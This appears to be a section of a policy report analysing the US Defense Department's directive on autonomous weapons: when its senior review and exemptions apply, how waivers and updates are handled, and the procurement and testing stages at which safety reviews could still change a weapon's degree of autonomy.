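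More capability does not always mean fewer human decisions. A drone that avoids collisions better, or explains its actions more clearly, might give its pilot more control. Jensen wants pilots to be able to ask the software after a flight why it acted as it did. But a firm competing for a contract will probably find it easier to sell a program that spares the pilot work than one that prompts the pilot more often. The licence fee could encourage either more or fewer human decisions, depending on whether pilots complain more about drones that act without approval or about drones that request it too often.

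A bad result does not automatically lead to less autonomy either. After the April crash, engineers corrected the autopilot and left it in charge of flying, which was surely right. They might respond to a mistaken attack in the same way, improving the target identification software without adding a human decision. They would need to test the new version to know whether that was enough. A substantial change may also need a fresh review under the US directive on autonomous weapons.

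Fast updates also carry a risk. *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, a government page on the standard from Open Arsenal, advertises the ability to send new behaviours to the entire uncrewed fleet simultaneously, which means a new fault would reach every drone as quickly as a repair.

A record of each software version would help to settle whether updates tend to increase or reduce autonomy. It would list the functions that gained or lost a human decision, the reason for each change, and how long the change took. A simple count of increases and reductions could mislead, because a program that starts with very little autonomy and performs well ought to gain some. It would be more useful to know how often the Air Force responded to serious faults by restricting the software, repairing it, retraining the pilots or accepting the risk. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Human AI mission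 debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE* describes a tool that could supply some of the data. The laboratory built it for the Experimental Operations Unit, whose pilots can use it to search mission and flight data after a sortie. It might show how often they had to correct a drone.

No such record is public, and it would contain little because the drones are not yet in regular service. The Air Force could also test the point directly. After a squadron had flown with the drones for a year or two, commanders could reduce the drones' autonomy for an exercise, require the pilots' consent at more steps, and see whether the squadron could still do its job.

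## The US directive on autonomous weapons and when its review applies

The fourth premise holds for a weapon if formal review comes too late to change the weapon's autonomy, or does not apply to the weapon at all. In the United States, the main test of this premise is the senior review under Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version in November 2012 (Department of Defense, 2012). The latest public version is the January 2023 revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023).

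The directive sets standards for every weapon with autonomous functions and requires top officials to approve some of them. It does not ban any weapons, though many people, including some in the department, think it does, according to the legal website Lawfare.

### What every weapon must show

The directive's general standards cover armed systems from guided missiles to uncrewed boats. They leave out cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and munitions that a person steers to the target. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service explains that this does not require manual control, because people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who studies a stretch of coast and sends a drone to hunt enemy boats there for an hour could therefore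 meet the standard without choosing which boats it attacks.

Every weapon must also go through realistic tests, whatever its route through procurement. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work against an enemy who adapts, and that it will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must break off the attack or get an operator's input before continuing. The console must show trained operators what the weapon is doing and how to turn its functions on and off.

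Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) noted that the 2012 version had required tests to "ensure" these results, which is stricter than the new wording. The softer wording is at least realistic, since no number of successful trials can ensure that a gun will never fire on a helicopter. The new text limits the area of an attack as well as its duration, which Scharre reads as ruling out autonomous weapons that roam without bounds.

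The directive gives no figure for how much confidence is sufficient. It requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". For the anti-drone gun, officials might accept one mistaken shot in 1,000 friendly flights, or they might require no more than one in 20,000.

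### Two approvals

When an autonomous weapon needs senior review, three officials must all approve it before formal development, and three must all approve it again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first approval, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. For weapons that fail, the directive's flow chart reads "Do not develop or field the system."

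The officials have different things to check each time:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, console, doctrine and training allow it |
| Mistakes | The design and planned use account for risks to anything that is not a target | Tests show that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly, and a monitoring scheme is in place |
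| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have done a full review |

The first approval therefore rests mostly on designs and plans, and the second on results. This is sensible given what evidence can exist at each point, but it means officials normally authorise formal development before anyone has measured how often the weapon attacks the wrong target.

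Neither list covers whether a design that left more decisions to humans could have done the job. Suppose an air force requires a drone that hunts moving missile launchers beyond the reach of any radio link. The reviewers would check whether the proposed drone allows appropriate human judgment for that task. They could refuse it, but nothing on either list would prompt them to ask whether the air force could instead use relay aircraft to keep an operator in contact.

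### Where the approvals fall

By the time of the first approval, the military service has normally settled its requirement and firms have often built prototypes. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive does not cover the science and technology stage, which consists of laboratory research, early prototypes and field experiments. Breaking Defense reported at the time that even the most advanced autonomous weapon programmes, including the Air Force's drone wingmen, were still at that stage. A demonstration like Swarm Forge's, in which drones strike mock tanks, needs no senior approval, regardless of how the drones choose their targets.

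Whether the first approval is too late depends on what the reviewers want to change. At Milestone B most of a programme's money is still unspent, so even a moderate flaw can justify stopping. Changing the design is harder. Smaller programmes have already finished their preliminary design review, so adding a bigger radio or a second operator's seat may mean redoing part of the design. The requirement is harder still to change, because the service that wrote it has by then built its plans, budget and contracts around it.

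At the second approval, unlike the first, officials have test results, but by then the service may have trained crews and paid for production. The main advantage of this approval is that programmes cannot easily avoid it. Because fielding covers any operational use, a unit that wants to take an experimental autonomous weapon to war needs the approval even if the weapon never had a Milestone B.

A programme can also ask for help much earlier. The 2023 directive created a working group of policy staff, lawyers, testers and technical specialists. On request, the group will tell a service whether a weapon needs review and what problems the reviewers might raise. Horowitz called it "essentially a clearing house", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). If a service consulted the group while drafting a requirement, the advice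 could affect the weapon's autonomy before anyone had fixed it, and the fourth premise would fail for that weapon. But the directive does not oblige services to ask, and no public record shows how often they ask or at what stage.

### Weapons that need no senior review

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to choose their own targets;
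- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people aboard, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous, if they fire only at equipment and not at people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which could include a radio jammer.

Weapons exempt from review still have to meet the general standards and pass their tests. The 2023 text also requires procurement rules to make programmes record why an exemption applies, once before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre considers this important because the 2012 version included no "box to check" in the procurement process, so a weapon could have gone through the whole process without anyone asking whether it needed review. The directive does not say who must check that the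 recorded reason is correct.

The same revision widened the exemptions. To qualify, a supervised weapon defending a base previously had to be located with people, so that someone could switch it off by hand. It can now be elsewhere, with a supervisor monitoring it over a network. Breaking Defense points out that the network could fail in an attack, and interprets the new rule as allowing the weapon to fire even then. This could save a base whose communications the enemy has jammed, but it could also let a faulty weapon keep firing when nobody can stop it.

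The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023, and Scharre noticed that it does not require attacks to be fast or numerous. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has a cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them even though senior officials had never approved the cannon. An official could hardly apply the exemption in good faith to a robot sent to find tanks, but in cases between those two, whether it applies depends largely on how the programme describes the mission.

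### A gun, a drone and an update

Three invented weapons show how the rules work.

A frigate has a gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to stop it. The gun is autonomous because it selects its targets, but it is exempt from the review because it is supervised and defends a crewed ship against fast attacks. The anti-drone gun at the air base is also exempt. If the navy moved its gun to an uncrewed boat, the gun would remain exempt, even against slow attackers. The navy would need approval if it removed the supervisor, let the gun fire at swimmers, or sent the boat out to attack shipping.

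Patriot falls under the same exemption when it defends troops against missiles in automatic mode, so the directive requires no senior review for the kind of US weapon with the best-documented record of killing friendly airmen. The exemption has a reasonable basis, because such weapons have decades of operating experience behind them and people inside a base under missile attack have no better option. The definition of a supervised weapon also offers some protection, because it requires that operators be able to stop an engagement in time. A strict official might decide that a crew with ten seconds and a misleading screen did not meet this definition, and refuse the exemption. But the directive does not require a programme to show in a trial that ordinary crews can intervene in time before it claims the exemption.

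If the drone's pilot marks a truck before jamming cuts the link, a person has selected the target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt. If designers built it to search the area after losing the link and attack any truck it finds, it is an autonomous weapon used for attack and needs both approvals.

Suppose the pilot marks the right truck, but the tracking software jumps to an ambulance parked beside it and the drone attacks the ambulance, which nobody selected. The drone still counts as semi-autonomous because the definition depends on what the weapon is *intended* to engage. Senior review is required for an autonomous drone that makes this mistake once in 10,000 attacks, but not for a semi-autonomous one that makes it once in 20. Ordinary testing ought to catch the semi-autonomous drone's higher error rate, but the three senior officials would not have to look at the results.

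The third case is a software update. Senior officials have approved an autonomous drone that hunts mobile radars, and the air force now wants it to attack fuel trucks as well. The directive calls for a new review if changes to a weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures are substantial enough to take it outside the earlier approval. Adding fuel trucks would probably require a new review, because they look much more like civilian vehicles than radars do. But if the first approval covered "military vehicles", the air force could argue that it already included fuel trucks.

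Scharre called this rule on modified weapons "particularly consequential". It is also the part of the directive that is hardest to apply to software. A programmer may retrain a target recogniser every few weeks, changing the algorithm each time, and somebody has to judge when those changes add up to a substantial difference. An update may also have no preliminary design review, so it is unclear when its formal development begins. The approval before fielding is easier to apply, because a service always has to release the update to its units.

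The Air Force's drone wingmen could one day raise this issue, although the service has promised that they will not use weapons autonomously. If no mode lets them select their own targets, they did not need senior review before the Air Force ordered them into production in June 2026. An update that added such a mode would turn them from semi-autonomous weapons into autonomous ones, and the directive would then require both approvals for an attack mission. By then the Air Force would already own the aircraft, and much of the software would exist.

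### What the public knows about reviews and waivers

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a report of the same year in which the Congressional Research Service also said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the review.

Breaking Defense gave two possible explanations, that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that those that did had received waivers. Scharre's remark about the missing box suggests a third, that some programmes never considered the matter. The lack of reviews therefore cannot show whether the directive had discouraged autonomous weapons, missed some of them, or come before them.

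Officials have said less since the 2023 revision. DefenseScoop asked repeatedly that year whether any weapon had gone through the process, but the department declined to discuss particular weapons. One senior official said in August 2023 that "we have started that process" but could not say more because the details were classified. This suggests that at least one weapon had entered the review, though the official might have meant only that the new procedure was in operation. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reported that the department still said little about how it applies the directive. None of these statements includes the number of approvals, refusals or waivers.

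Any of the officials who conduct the reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for waivers. But a waiver removes only the senior review, and the weapon must still meet the general standards, go through testing and have a legal review.

The Deputy Secretary also receives monthly progress reports from the managers of the department's urgent AI and drone projects. The deputy could therefore know that a drone is three months behind when deciding whether to skip a review that might take another three. Someone has to be able to make that decision in a war, and a senior civilian is a defensible choice. But the directive does not require the deputy to consult anyone who is responsible only for safety.

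The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days of issuing it, describe the weapon, and give the reason and expected duration. The requirement also covers any directive that replaces this one, according to the text of the law reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory. Until the end of 2029, an earlier act also requires annual reports to the same committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

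In *The NDAA*, an analysis of the act's AI provisions, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain that the notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. They point out that the department does not have to notify the committees again if it extends a waiver beyond the expected date, so a temporary exception could last for years with little scrutiny. The law also does not require anyone to publish the notices, so the committees may know how often the department has used waivers while the public does not.

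Another route may avoid notification altogether. The Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in law, including those in the directive, which is a policy. There is no public evidence that the board has used this power on a senior review. If it did, lawyers could disagree about whether the waiver was "under" the directive, and the notification law mentions only waivers of that kind.

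### A clearer procedure or an easier way through

The directive's drafters see it mainly as a way to make officials take responsibility. Horowitz told reporters that the revision was meant to give people inside and outside the Pentagon a common understanding of the rules, and called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Scharre thought the 2012 version had left officials unsure whom to approach or how to begin a review. The revised process has a named office, a flow chart and a working group, so a programme manager who suspects that a weapon needs review at least knows what to do next.

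Critics reply that a clear review process still allows autonomous weapons to be approved. Mary Wareham, who helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive is "not a policy of self-restraint" and makes it easier for the United States to develop autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch objects that the 2023 version kept significant loopholes from the 2012 version, including the waiver. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers a green light, because they could now see which criteria they had to meet.

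The two sides disagree more about what the directive should do than about what it does. Wareham's campaign wants a treaty that prohibits some weapons, an aim that no approval procedure could satisfy. Scharre and Horowitz, who helped to write the policy, judge it by whether officials will follow it. Neither side has a public example of a review that led a programme to give people more control, which is the evidence that matters for the fourth premise.

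The directive requires a programme to decide before formal development, years before the weapon reaches troops, whether the weapon needs review. That is early enough to improve a console or plan better tests, but usually too late to influence the requirements for reaction time, range and crew size that led designers to automate. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs is responsible for assessing such requirements, but the directive does not require the Chairman's approval for a programme to go ahead.

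### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to issue an updated directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for the use of AI in national security. The updated directive must fit that policy, which requires agencies to speed up adoption by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to test AI systems rigorously and make sure they are reliable and controllable.

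The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A system could meet this definition without human judgment over each use of force. If the air force studied its gun's mistakes every Friday and sent out a fix the following week, it could claim to have monitored outcomes and corrected them, even though the sergeant had no time to stop any particular shot.

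The deadlines are also in an odd order. The rewrite was due on 3 September, a month before the deadline for the department and the intelligence agencies to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. If the new directive was to rely on those methods, its drafters would have had to finish it before they knew what the methods were.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order. Gallego (2026) asked whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops and requested answers to six questions by 26 June. Besides friendly fire and harm to civilians, he raised the danger that an enemy could deliberately cause an accident by deceiving a weapon the department had fielded in haste. US forces depend on allies for bases and overflight permission, and could lose both if an accident killed local people. Gallego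 asked whether the department had assessed this threat and whether it briefs its allies on autonomous weapons in their territory.

Gallego had received no reply when NOTUS reported on the letter the following week in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require a human in the loop, since it lets officials approve weapons that choose their own targets.

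Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon by then, was less worried than Gallego because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. He also wanted Congress, which is considering its own rules, to write the central role of human decisions into law. Commanders have reason to reject a weapon that fails often, but less reason to reject one that makes rare mistakes. For example, a gun that stops nearly every drone and hits one friendly aircraft in 20,000 flights will look reliable to the people it protects.

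### What the new definitions could change

The directive's definitions determine which weapons the reviewers see, so a small change of wording could matter more than a new checklist. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) concentrates on the phrase "specific target group". If an operator selects a particular formation of enemy tanks and sends a swarm of drones to destroy it, the drones are semi-autonomous. But the tanks may have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive 20 minutes later. If the drones then search the area for tanks that seem to belong to the original formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected. A time limit, or a rule that the drones must keep the tanks in view from the moment of selection, would remove the ambiguity.

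The article also describes weapons that could operate autonomously but that commanders use in a more restricted way. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack. Because the directive classifies weapons by their intended use, such a restriction can keep a drone that could operate autonomously in the semi-autonomous category.

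That rule lets cautious commanders use good tracking software without waiting for three senior officials to approve it. It also leaves a gap that supports the fourth premise. If a commander later wants to lift the restriction, the directive requires specific approval, but by then the firm has finished the formal development that an earlier review should have preceded. The reviewers could still refuse, but they would have missed the chance to influence the design while changes were cheap.

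Bondar and Mande, writing for CSIS, would widen the directive's scope much further. They argue that the definition still leads people to look at the drone or missile, although the software that commands many drones may be what picks the targets. They think the rules should apply where the decision to attack happens, so they want the directive to cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human action, even if the munition itself only follows orders. A battle management program that assigned targets to simple drones would then need review, whereas today its developers might describe it as a planning tool. Bondar and Mande also want the United States to begin experimenting with such software at once, and they do not intend the review to slow it down.

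A broader definition would be harder to administer, because a command program might connect dozens of sensors and weapons, and its owners would change it constantly. Reviewing each substantial change could overwhelm a working group whose members also have other jobs. A narrower definition would give reviewers time to examine each weapon closely, but they would see few weapons.

No report of a revised directive had appeared by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The plans for the Autonomous Warfare Command that Vincent described on 2 December include dates for new robotics careers and for talks with Congress, but none for the directive. The department may have missed the deadline or finished a text without releasing it. A law from fiscal 2024 requires it to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain why, so some members of Congress could learn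 of a new version before the public.

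## Where a safety review could still change the outcome

To change how autonomous a weapon becomes, a reviewer needs evidence to judge it by, the power to stop or alter the programme, and a change easy enough to make that someone will accept it. Reviewers seldom have all three at once. Patriot's testers had good evidence that training was poor but no power to change it. An official who doubts a requirement for twenty drones per operator could correct it by editing one line, but nobody has flown the drones at that point, so there is no evidence from flights to judge it by. Somebody could intervene at seven points in the life of the anti-drone gun, from the statement of need to its daily use at the base.

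### The statement of need

A change costs least before the air force has decided to buy a gun. The evidence is also most general at that stage: attack reports, accidents with older weapons, and research on how people supervise machines. A review can still use it to ask whether nets and concrete shelters would protect the aircraft without any weapon that selects targets.

Goussac and Boulanin want states to ask this kind of question before buying any military AI. They reviewed policy documents and research, interviewed selected officials and other specialists, and held a closed workshop. They also examined how Ukraine, the United States and Britain have tried to buy AI faster, treating the three as illustrations, not typical cases. They derived three demands from states' legal duties and political commitments: buyers should establish whether and why they need the AI, keep an independent ability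 to test suppliers' claims, and make clear who is responsible for each decision. This method can show what states' duties and commitments imply, but not whether buyers who meet the demands end up with safer weapons.

In the United States, the military service that wants a weapon also decides whether it needs one, and outsiders have influence mainly through funding. Closer contact with firms could help, because buyers have to explain to a supplier what the weapon is for. Goussac and Boulanin warn that this contact could also let firms shape what the military believes it needs.

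A country at war may have little time for this stage. Ukrainian units can buy directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products run by Brave1, a state initiative that connects the armed forces with technology firms, and a unit that is losing vehicles to drones every night will not commission a study of the alternatives first. Ukraine's digital ministry has said it does not intend to propose any regulation of AI in defence, because it wants rapid innovation. Products that Brave1 funds or lists must reportedly pass a legal and ethical review, though few details are public. In a system like this, the best time for a safety review is before a product enters the catalogue, because a single check then covers every unit that later buys it.

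### Legal review from the study stage

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state is studying or developing a weapon as well as when it is buying one, so lawyers could review the design before the weapon is built.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I does not bind the United States, which has not joined the protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy. Few parties to the protocol are known to review weapons systematically. The duty to review new weapons is harder to apply to software because the treaty defines neither "new" nor "weapon". Goussac and Boulanin point out that developers keep changing military AI, so it is unclear when a version becomes new enough to need a review. Some programs that influence an attack,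 such as one that ranks targets for a commander, might not count as weapons.

A legal review is also narrower than a safety review. The law of armed conflict protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded, but it does not generally forbid a force from shooting down its own aircraft by accident. Both aircraft that Patriot destroyed in 2003 were friendly military jets, so lawyers could correctly have found Patriot lawful. They would have more grounds to object to an attack drone that might mistake an ambulance for a truck. Even then, they might approve it for use at sea and forbid its use in towns, which would restrict commanders without changing the design.

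Formal review of every version would slow urgent purchases. Lawyers who join a project at the study stage can avoid some of that delay by raising problems while they are easy to fix. But at that stage they can judge only what designers intend, so they have to review the weapon again when there are test results.

### The requirement

At the requirements stage, officials can still change the number of operators, the reaction time or the range for little more than the cost of new analysis. They can also specify what the weapon must never do and what its crew must be able to do.

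Fasano and Silva call the first kind of rule a negative requirement. Under their method, engineers start from a hazard, such as a helicopter landing during a raid, and turn it into a prohibition, such as never firing into the landing corridor while it is open. They record which part of the system must enforce the rule, test it in realistic scenarios, and repeat the tests after every software update. Separate enforcement software, which Fasano and Silva call a "sidecar", would block any action that broke a rule.

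A sidecar could enforce some prohibitions much better than others. To keep the gun from firing into the corridor, it needs only the direction of the barrel and a map. To keep the gun from firing at helicopters anywhere, it would have to recognise a helicopter, probably with the same radar and camera that caused the mission software's error. Rules about place, time and direction are therefore more useful to officials than rules about types of target. But if the gun never fires into the corridor, enemy drones can use the corridor to reach the base.

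Fasano and Silva developed their method from documents and case material and applied it to a representative underwater drone programme. They did not test it on real software, so its effect on error rates is unknown.

A longer list of possible rules comes from CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) collects 565 "risk elements" from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, and sorts them into 13 categories. It words each one as a question that an official can turn into a "shall statement", the form contracts use to set out a supplier's obligations. For example, "Can the operator tell when the gun is in automatic mode?" would become "The console shall show at all times whether the gun is in automatic mode", which a tester can check.

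One of CNA's categories is the necessity of autonomy, meaning whether its military advantage justifies the added risk. This would help fill the gap in what senior reviewers must check under the US directive. Another category covers how far users can adjust the degree of autonomy as conditions change. Stumborg and colleagues recommended making such safeguards a mandatory key performance parameter, so that managers could not easily trade them for speed or a lower price.

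A programme that worked through all 565 questions might learn little from many of them, and a hurried one might simply tick them off. A "yes" to whether the sergeant can stop the gun also says nothing about how often the sergeant will. For that, the air force needs a requirement with a number in it, such as this one:

> Each simulated raid shall involve 19 attacking drones and one friendly helicopter that the display wrongly shows as a drone. Crews with standard training shall prevent the gun from firing at the helicopter in at least 90% of raids, with 95% confidence, and shall still destroy every drone before it comes within 500 m.

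The second half prevents a crew from passing by stopping every shot, which would save every helicopter. To show with 95% confidence that the 90% figure is met, testers would need 29 crews, all of which save the helicopter. If one crew failed, they would need 46 crews in total, and if two failed, 61. Each crew should face this raid only once, mixed in with ordinary raids, because a crew that has already seen the mislabelled helicopter will look for it next time.

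The air force could run this test on a mock console before any firm builds a gun. If most crews failed because they had only about four seconds for each target, officials would learn that their requirements conflicted. They could then pay for a better radar, add a second gun or stop helicopter flights during raids. Engineers could choose how to meet the requirement, whether with a clearer display, a consent switch or better identification.

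Any figure is partly arbitrary, and 90% might exclude the only gun available in time for a war. Officials could then accept a lower figure for a stated period, knowing what risk they were taking. A bigger problem in the United States is that an outsider who thinks the crew too small can object but usually can't block the document.

### The contract

The buyer may never again have as much power over suppliers as it does before signing the contract, when it can still turn to a rival firm. The contract determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable if the weapon fails.

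Test access is one of the contract terms worth securing. If the air force is entitled only to a demonstration, the firm can choose the weather and the targets. The air force's testers can look for the causes of failures if the contract entitles them to run their own scenarios and read the software's internal records. In 2022 the Department of Defense called for standard contract wording on independent testing, performance monitoring and what happens when the military cannot use a product in line with the department's ethical principles.

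Data rights determine who may see, copy and use a weapon's technical data. Without them, the air force may have to rely on the original firm for every repair, on its price and schedule. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, its defence bill for fiscal 2027 would make contractors justify any restrictions on technical data. Firms could respond by raising prices, and some commercial software companies might decline to bid.

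The buyer can also order a few weapons first and take an option, which is a right to buy more later on agreed terms. Suppose 100 guns cost $190 million if the air force orders them all at once. If it orders 10 first and takes an option on the other 90, each gun costs $2 million, so the full 100 would cost $200 million. If trials on the first 10 show that the guns are unusable, the air force has spent $20 million instead of $190 million. Ordering in stages costs $10 million more if the guns are good and saves $170 million if they are not, so it saves money on average if the chance that the guns are unusable is above about 5.6%. However, the other 90 guns arrive later, and in a war the delay may matter more than the money.

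Some proposals would make firms produce evidence before they win a contract. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to require AI systems to meet standards for privacy, robustness, verification, explainability and human oversight before a contract is awarded. Firms would record their tests, training data, known failures and suitable uses on a standard form called a model card. This would provide some evidence earlier, but a card filled in before the system is finished can describe only an early version. Small firms might also struggle with the paperwork.

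Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states write their commitments on responsible AI into their procurement processes, including requirements and contracts, and publish what they expect from suppliers, such as acceptable error rates and test methods. Published figures would help firms design for safety from the start, though an enemy might also learn from them. Goussac and Boulanin also recommend that states discuss procurement in international talks on military AI, which could spread good practice but is unlikely to affect a weapon already out to tender.

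### A supplier's own limits

Suppliers can also restrict how a military uses their products. In February 2026 the Pentagon disagreed over contract terms with Anthropic, whose AI model Claude it was already using. ARI writes that Anthropic wanted to preserve safety guardrails and the Pentagon wanted to preserve full capabilities. Basumallik and colleagues note that the directive on autonomous weapons featured prominently in the dispute. Anthropic sued the Trump administration in March. According to press reports cited by ARI, the military used Claude in strikes on Iran that month as part of Maven, a system that helps identify targets.

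A supplier may know better than its customer how its software fails, so it can have good evidence before a government tester does. Its power to change the outcome is less secure, because if it refuses to sign, the buyer can go to a competitor that accepts the buyer's terms. Once the software is part of military operations, ending the contract becomes expensive for both sides.

Whether a firm should have this power is debatable. An elected government is accountable for how its forces fight, while a company answers to its owners and might withdraw support in the middle of a war. A limit that both sides agree before signing the contract is easier to defend, because commanders can plan around it. Private limits are still a poor substitute for public rules, since they protect people only from the products of firms that insist on them.

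### The prototype

Prototype tests give the reviewer the first results from the weapon itself, when the air force owns only one or two. Testers can discover that the gun fires at helicopters that have the sun behind them, and engineers can still move a camera or add a second seat. Changing the basic design is already harder by then, as it was for the Navy's carrier drone.

However, there may be no requirement for anyone outside the programme to examine the evidence. In the United States, senior review does not apply to prototypes and field experiments. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require rules on testing and human oversight before prototyping as well as before formal development and fielding. Requiring an extra approval before prototyping could discourage the cheap experiments that produce the evidence. A lighter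 rule could allow any experiment on a test range but require the programme to report failures to someone outside it before formal development.

Britain is deliberately shortening the time between experiment and service. Its Integrated Procurement Model, which the Ministry of Defence adopted in February 2024, allows at most five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones. Programmes use spiral development by default, starting with a minimum usable version that reaches the forces quickly. The model also adds expert checks at the start of a programme, when changes are still cheap.

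The ministry set out its rules on AI in a separate directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), in November 2024. The directive requires "ambitious, safe and responsible" practices in every defence project that includes AI, whereas the American senior review covers only some autonomous weapons. Each part of the ministry has also named a senior officer for responsible AI, whose job includes making sure that part has suitable processes. In November 2025 the ministry launched a pilot called the AI Model Arena, which tests models against its benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security.

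Goussac and Boulanin found that the British defence ministry's procurement model does not explain how the ministry's commitment to responsible AI applies to purchases. The model's early checks could catch an unsafe requirement, but their stated purpose is to improve decisions in general. A programme could therefore face a firm deadline but a less definite duty to show that its crew can control the weapon. Defenders of spiral development reply that a complete solution may arrive too late to be useful, and that soldiers find problems that testers miss. Their argument is more persuasive if people, rather than the weapon, select the targets in the first version.

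### The production decision and the cost of waiting

By the time of the production decision, the air force should have results from realistic missions with ordinary crews. Officials also have clear authority to refuse, as Weinberger did with the Sergeant York. But factories, training courses and war plans depend on approval by then, so only a serious flaw will stop the programme.

In wartime, every month of further testing also leaves troops without the weapon. Suppose a base has 3,000 friendly flights a month with four people on each, every mistaken shot kills all four, and the gun would prevent all deaths from drone attacks. The table gives the average number of lives that fielding the gun would save each month.

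| Gun's error rate | Drones would otherwise kill 2 a month | Drones would otherwise kill 20 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 flights | 1.4 saved | 19.4 saved |
| 1 in 1,000 flights | 10 lost | 8 saved |

If drones would kill 20 people a month, the gun saves lives at either error rate. Officials should field it at once and continue testing while it is in service, perhaps with fewer helicopter flights. If drones would kill only two people a month, the decision depends on which error rate is correct, and finding out could take about 3,000 trials. If officials think the two rates are equally likely, they should wait, because fielding the gun untested would lose an average of 4.3 lives a month. The argument from urgency is therefore strongest when no plausible test result would change the decision. Officials may also be able to compromise, for example by fielding the gun with its automatic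 mode disabled until the trials are finished.

The reviewer's independence matters most at this point, because so many people want the system approved. PolicyRisk reports that under the Senate bill, the commander of a proposed robotics command would be the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems. That commander would know the equipment well but would also be waiting to use it.

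### Software updates

An update can be cheap, and a force considering one may already have thousands of hours of service data. The update can restore a human decision if the weapon's sensors, communication links and crew can support one. In the United States, outside review of an update depends on whether the change is "substantial".

Congress has ordered a common framework for assessing the AI models the Department of Defense uses. Basumallik and colleagues report that the framework is due by June 2027, with assessments of major systems by January 2028. Developers may release many versions of their models in that time. The assessments are compulsory only for systems with at least 500 users a year, so a small drone unit's software might be exempt.

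Reviewing every update in full would be unworkable in a war like Ukraine's, where an enemy can find a countermeasure to new software within months. If each review took six weeks, a force could lose much of an update's benefit before its units received it. The air force could reserve full reviews for updates that add a type of target, remove a human decision or relax a negative requirement. Automated tests could check the rest against the fixed prohibitions overnight. A programme would still need someone independent to decide which updates need a full review, because a retrained target recogniser can behave differently even if its list of targets stays the same.

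### Service use

Once the gun is in service, its commander can switch off the automatic mode within minutes, without a new contract. No other reviewer can act so quickly. But a restriction like this can leave troops exposed, as happened in 2003 when the Patriot batteries lost their authority to fire.

Stumborg and colleagues intended their risk elements for commanders as well as buyers. Before a mission, a commander could use them as a checklist, with questions such as whether the planned area or duration exceeds the one assumed in the original risk assessment. This is useful because a force may send a weapon somewhere its testers never considered. A surprise attack would leave no time for a long list, so staff would have to settle most of the answers in advance.

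Commanders also need to know about failures at other bases. The Senate committee's bill would create a central record of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Near misses are especially valuable because they provide evidence of problems without anyone being killed. Crews may not report them if they expect blame. A detailed record could also show an enemy how to deceive the weapon, so the department would probably have to classify some of it.

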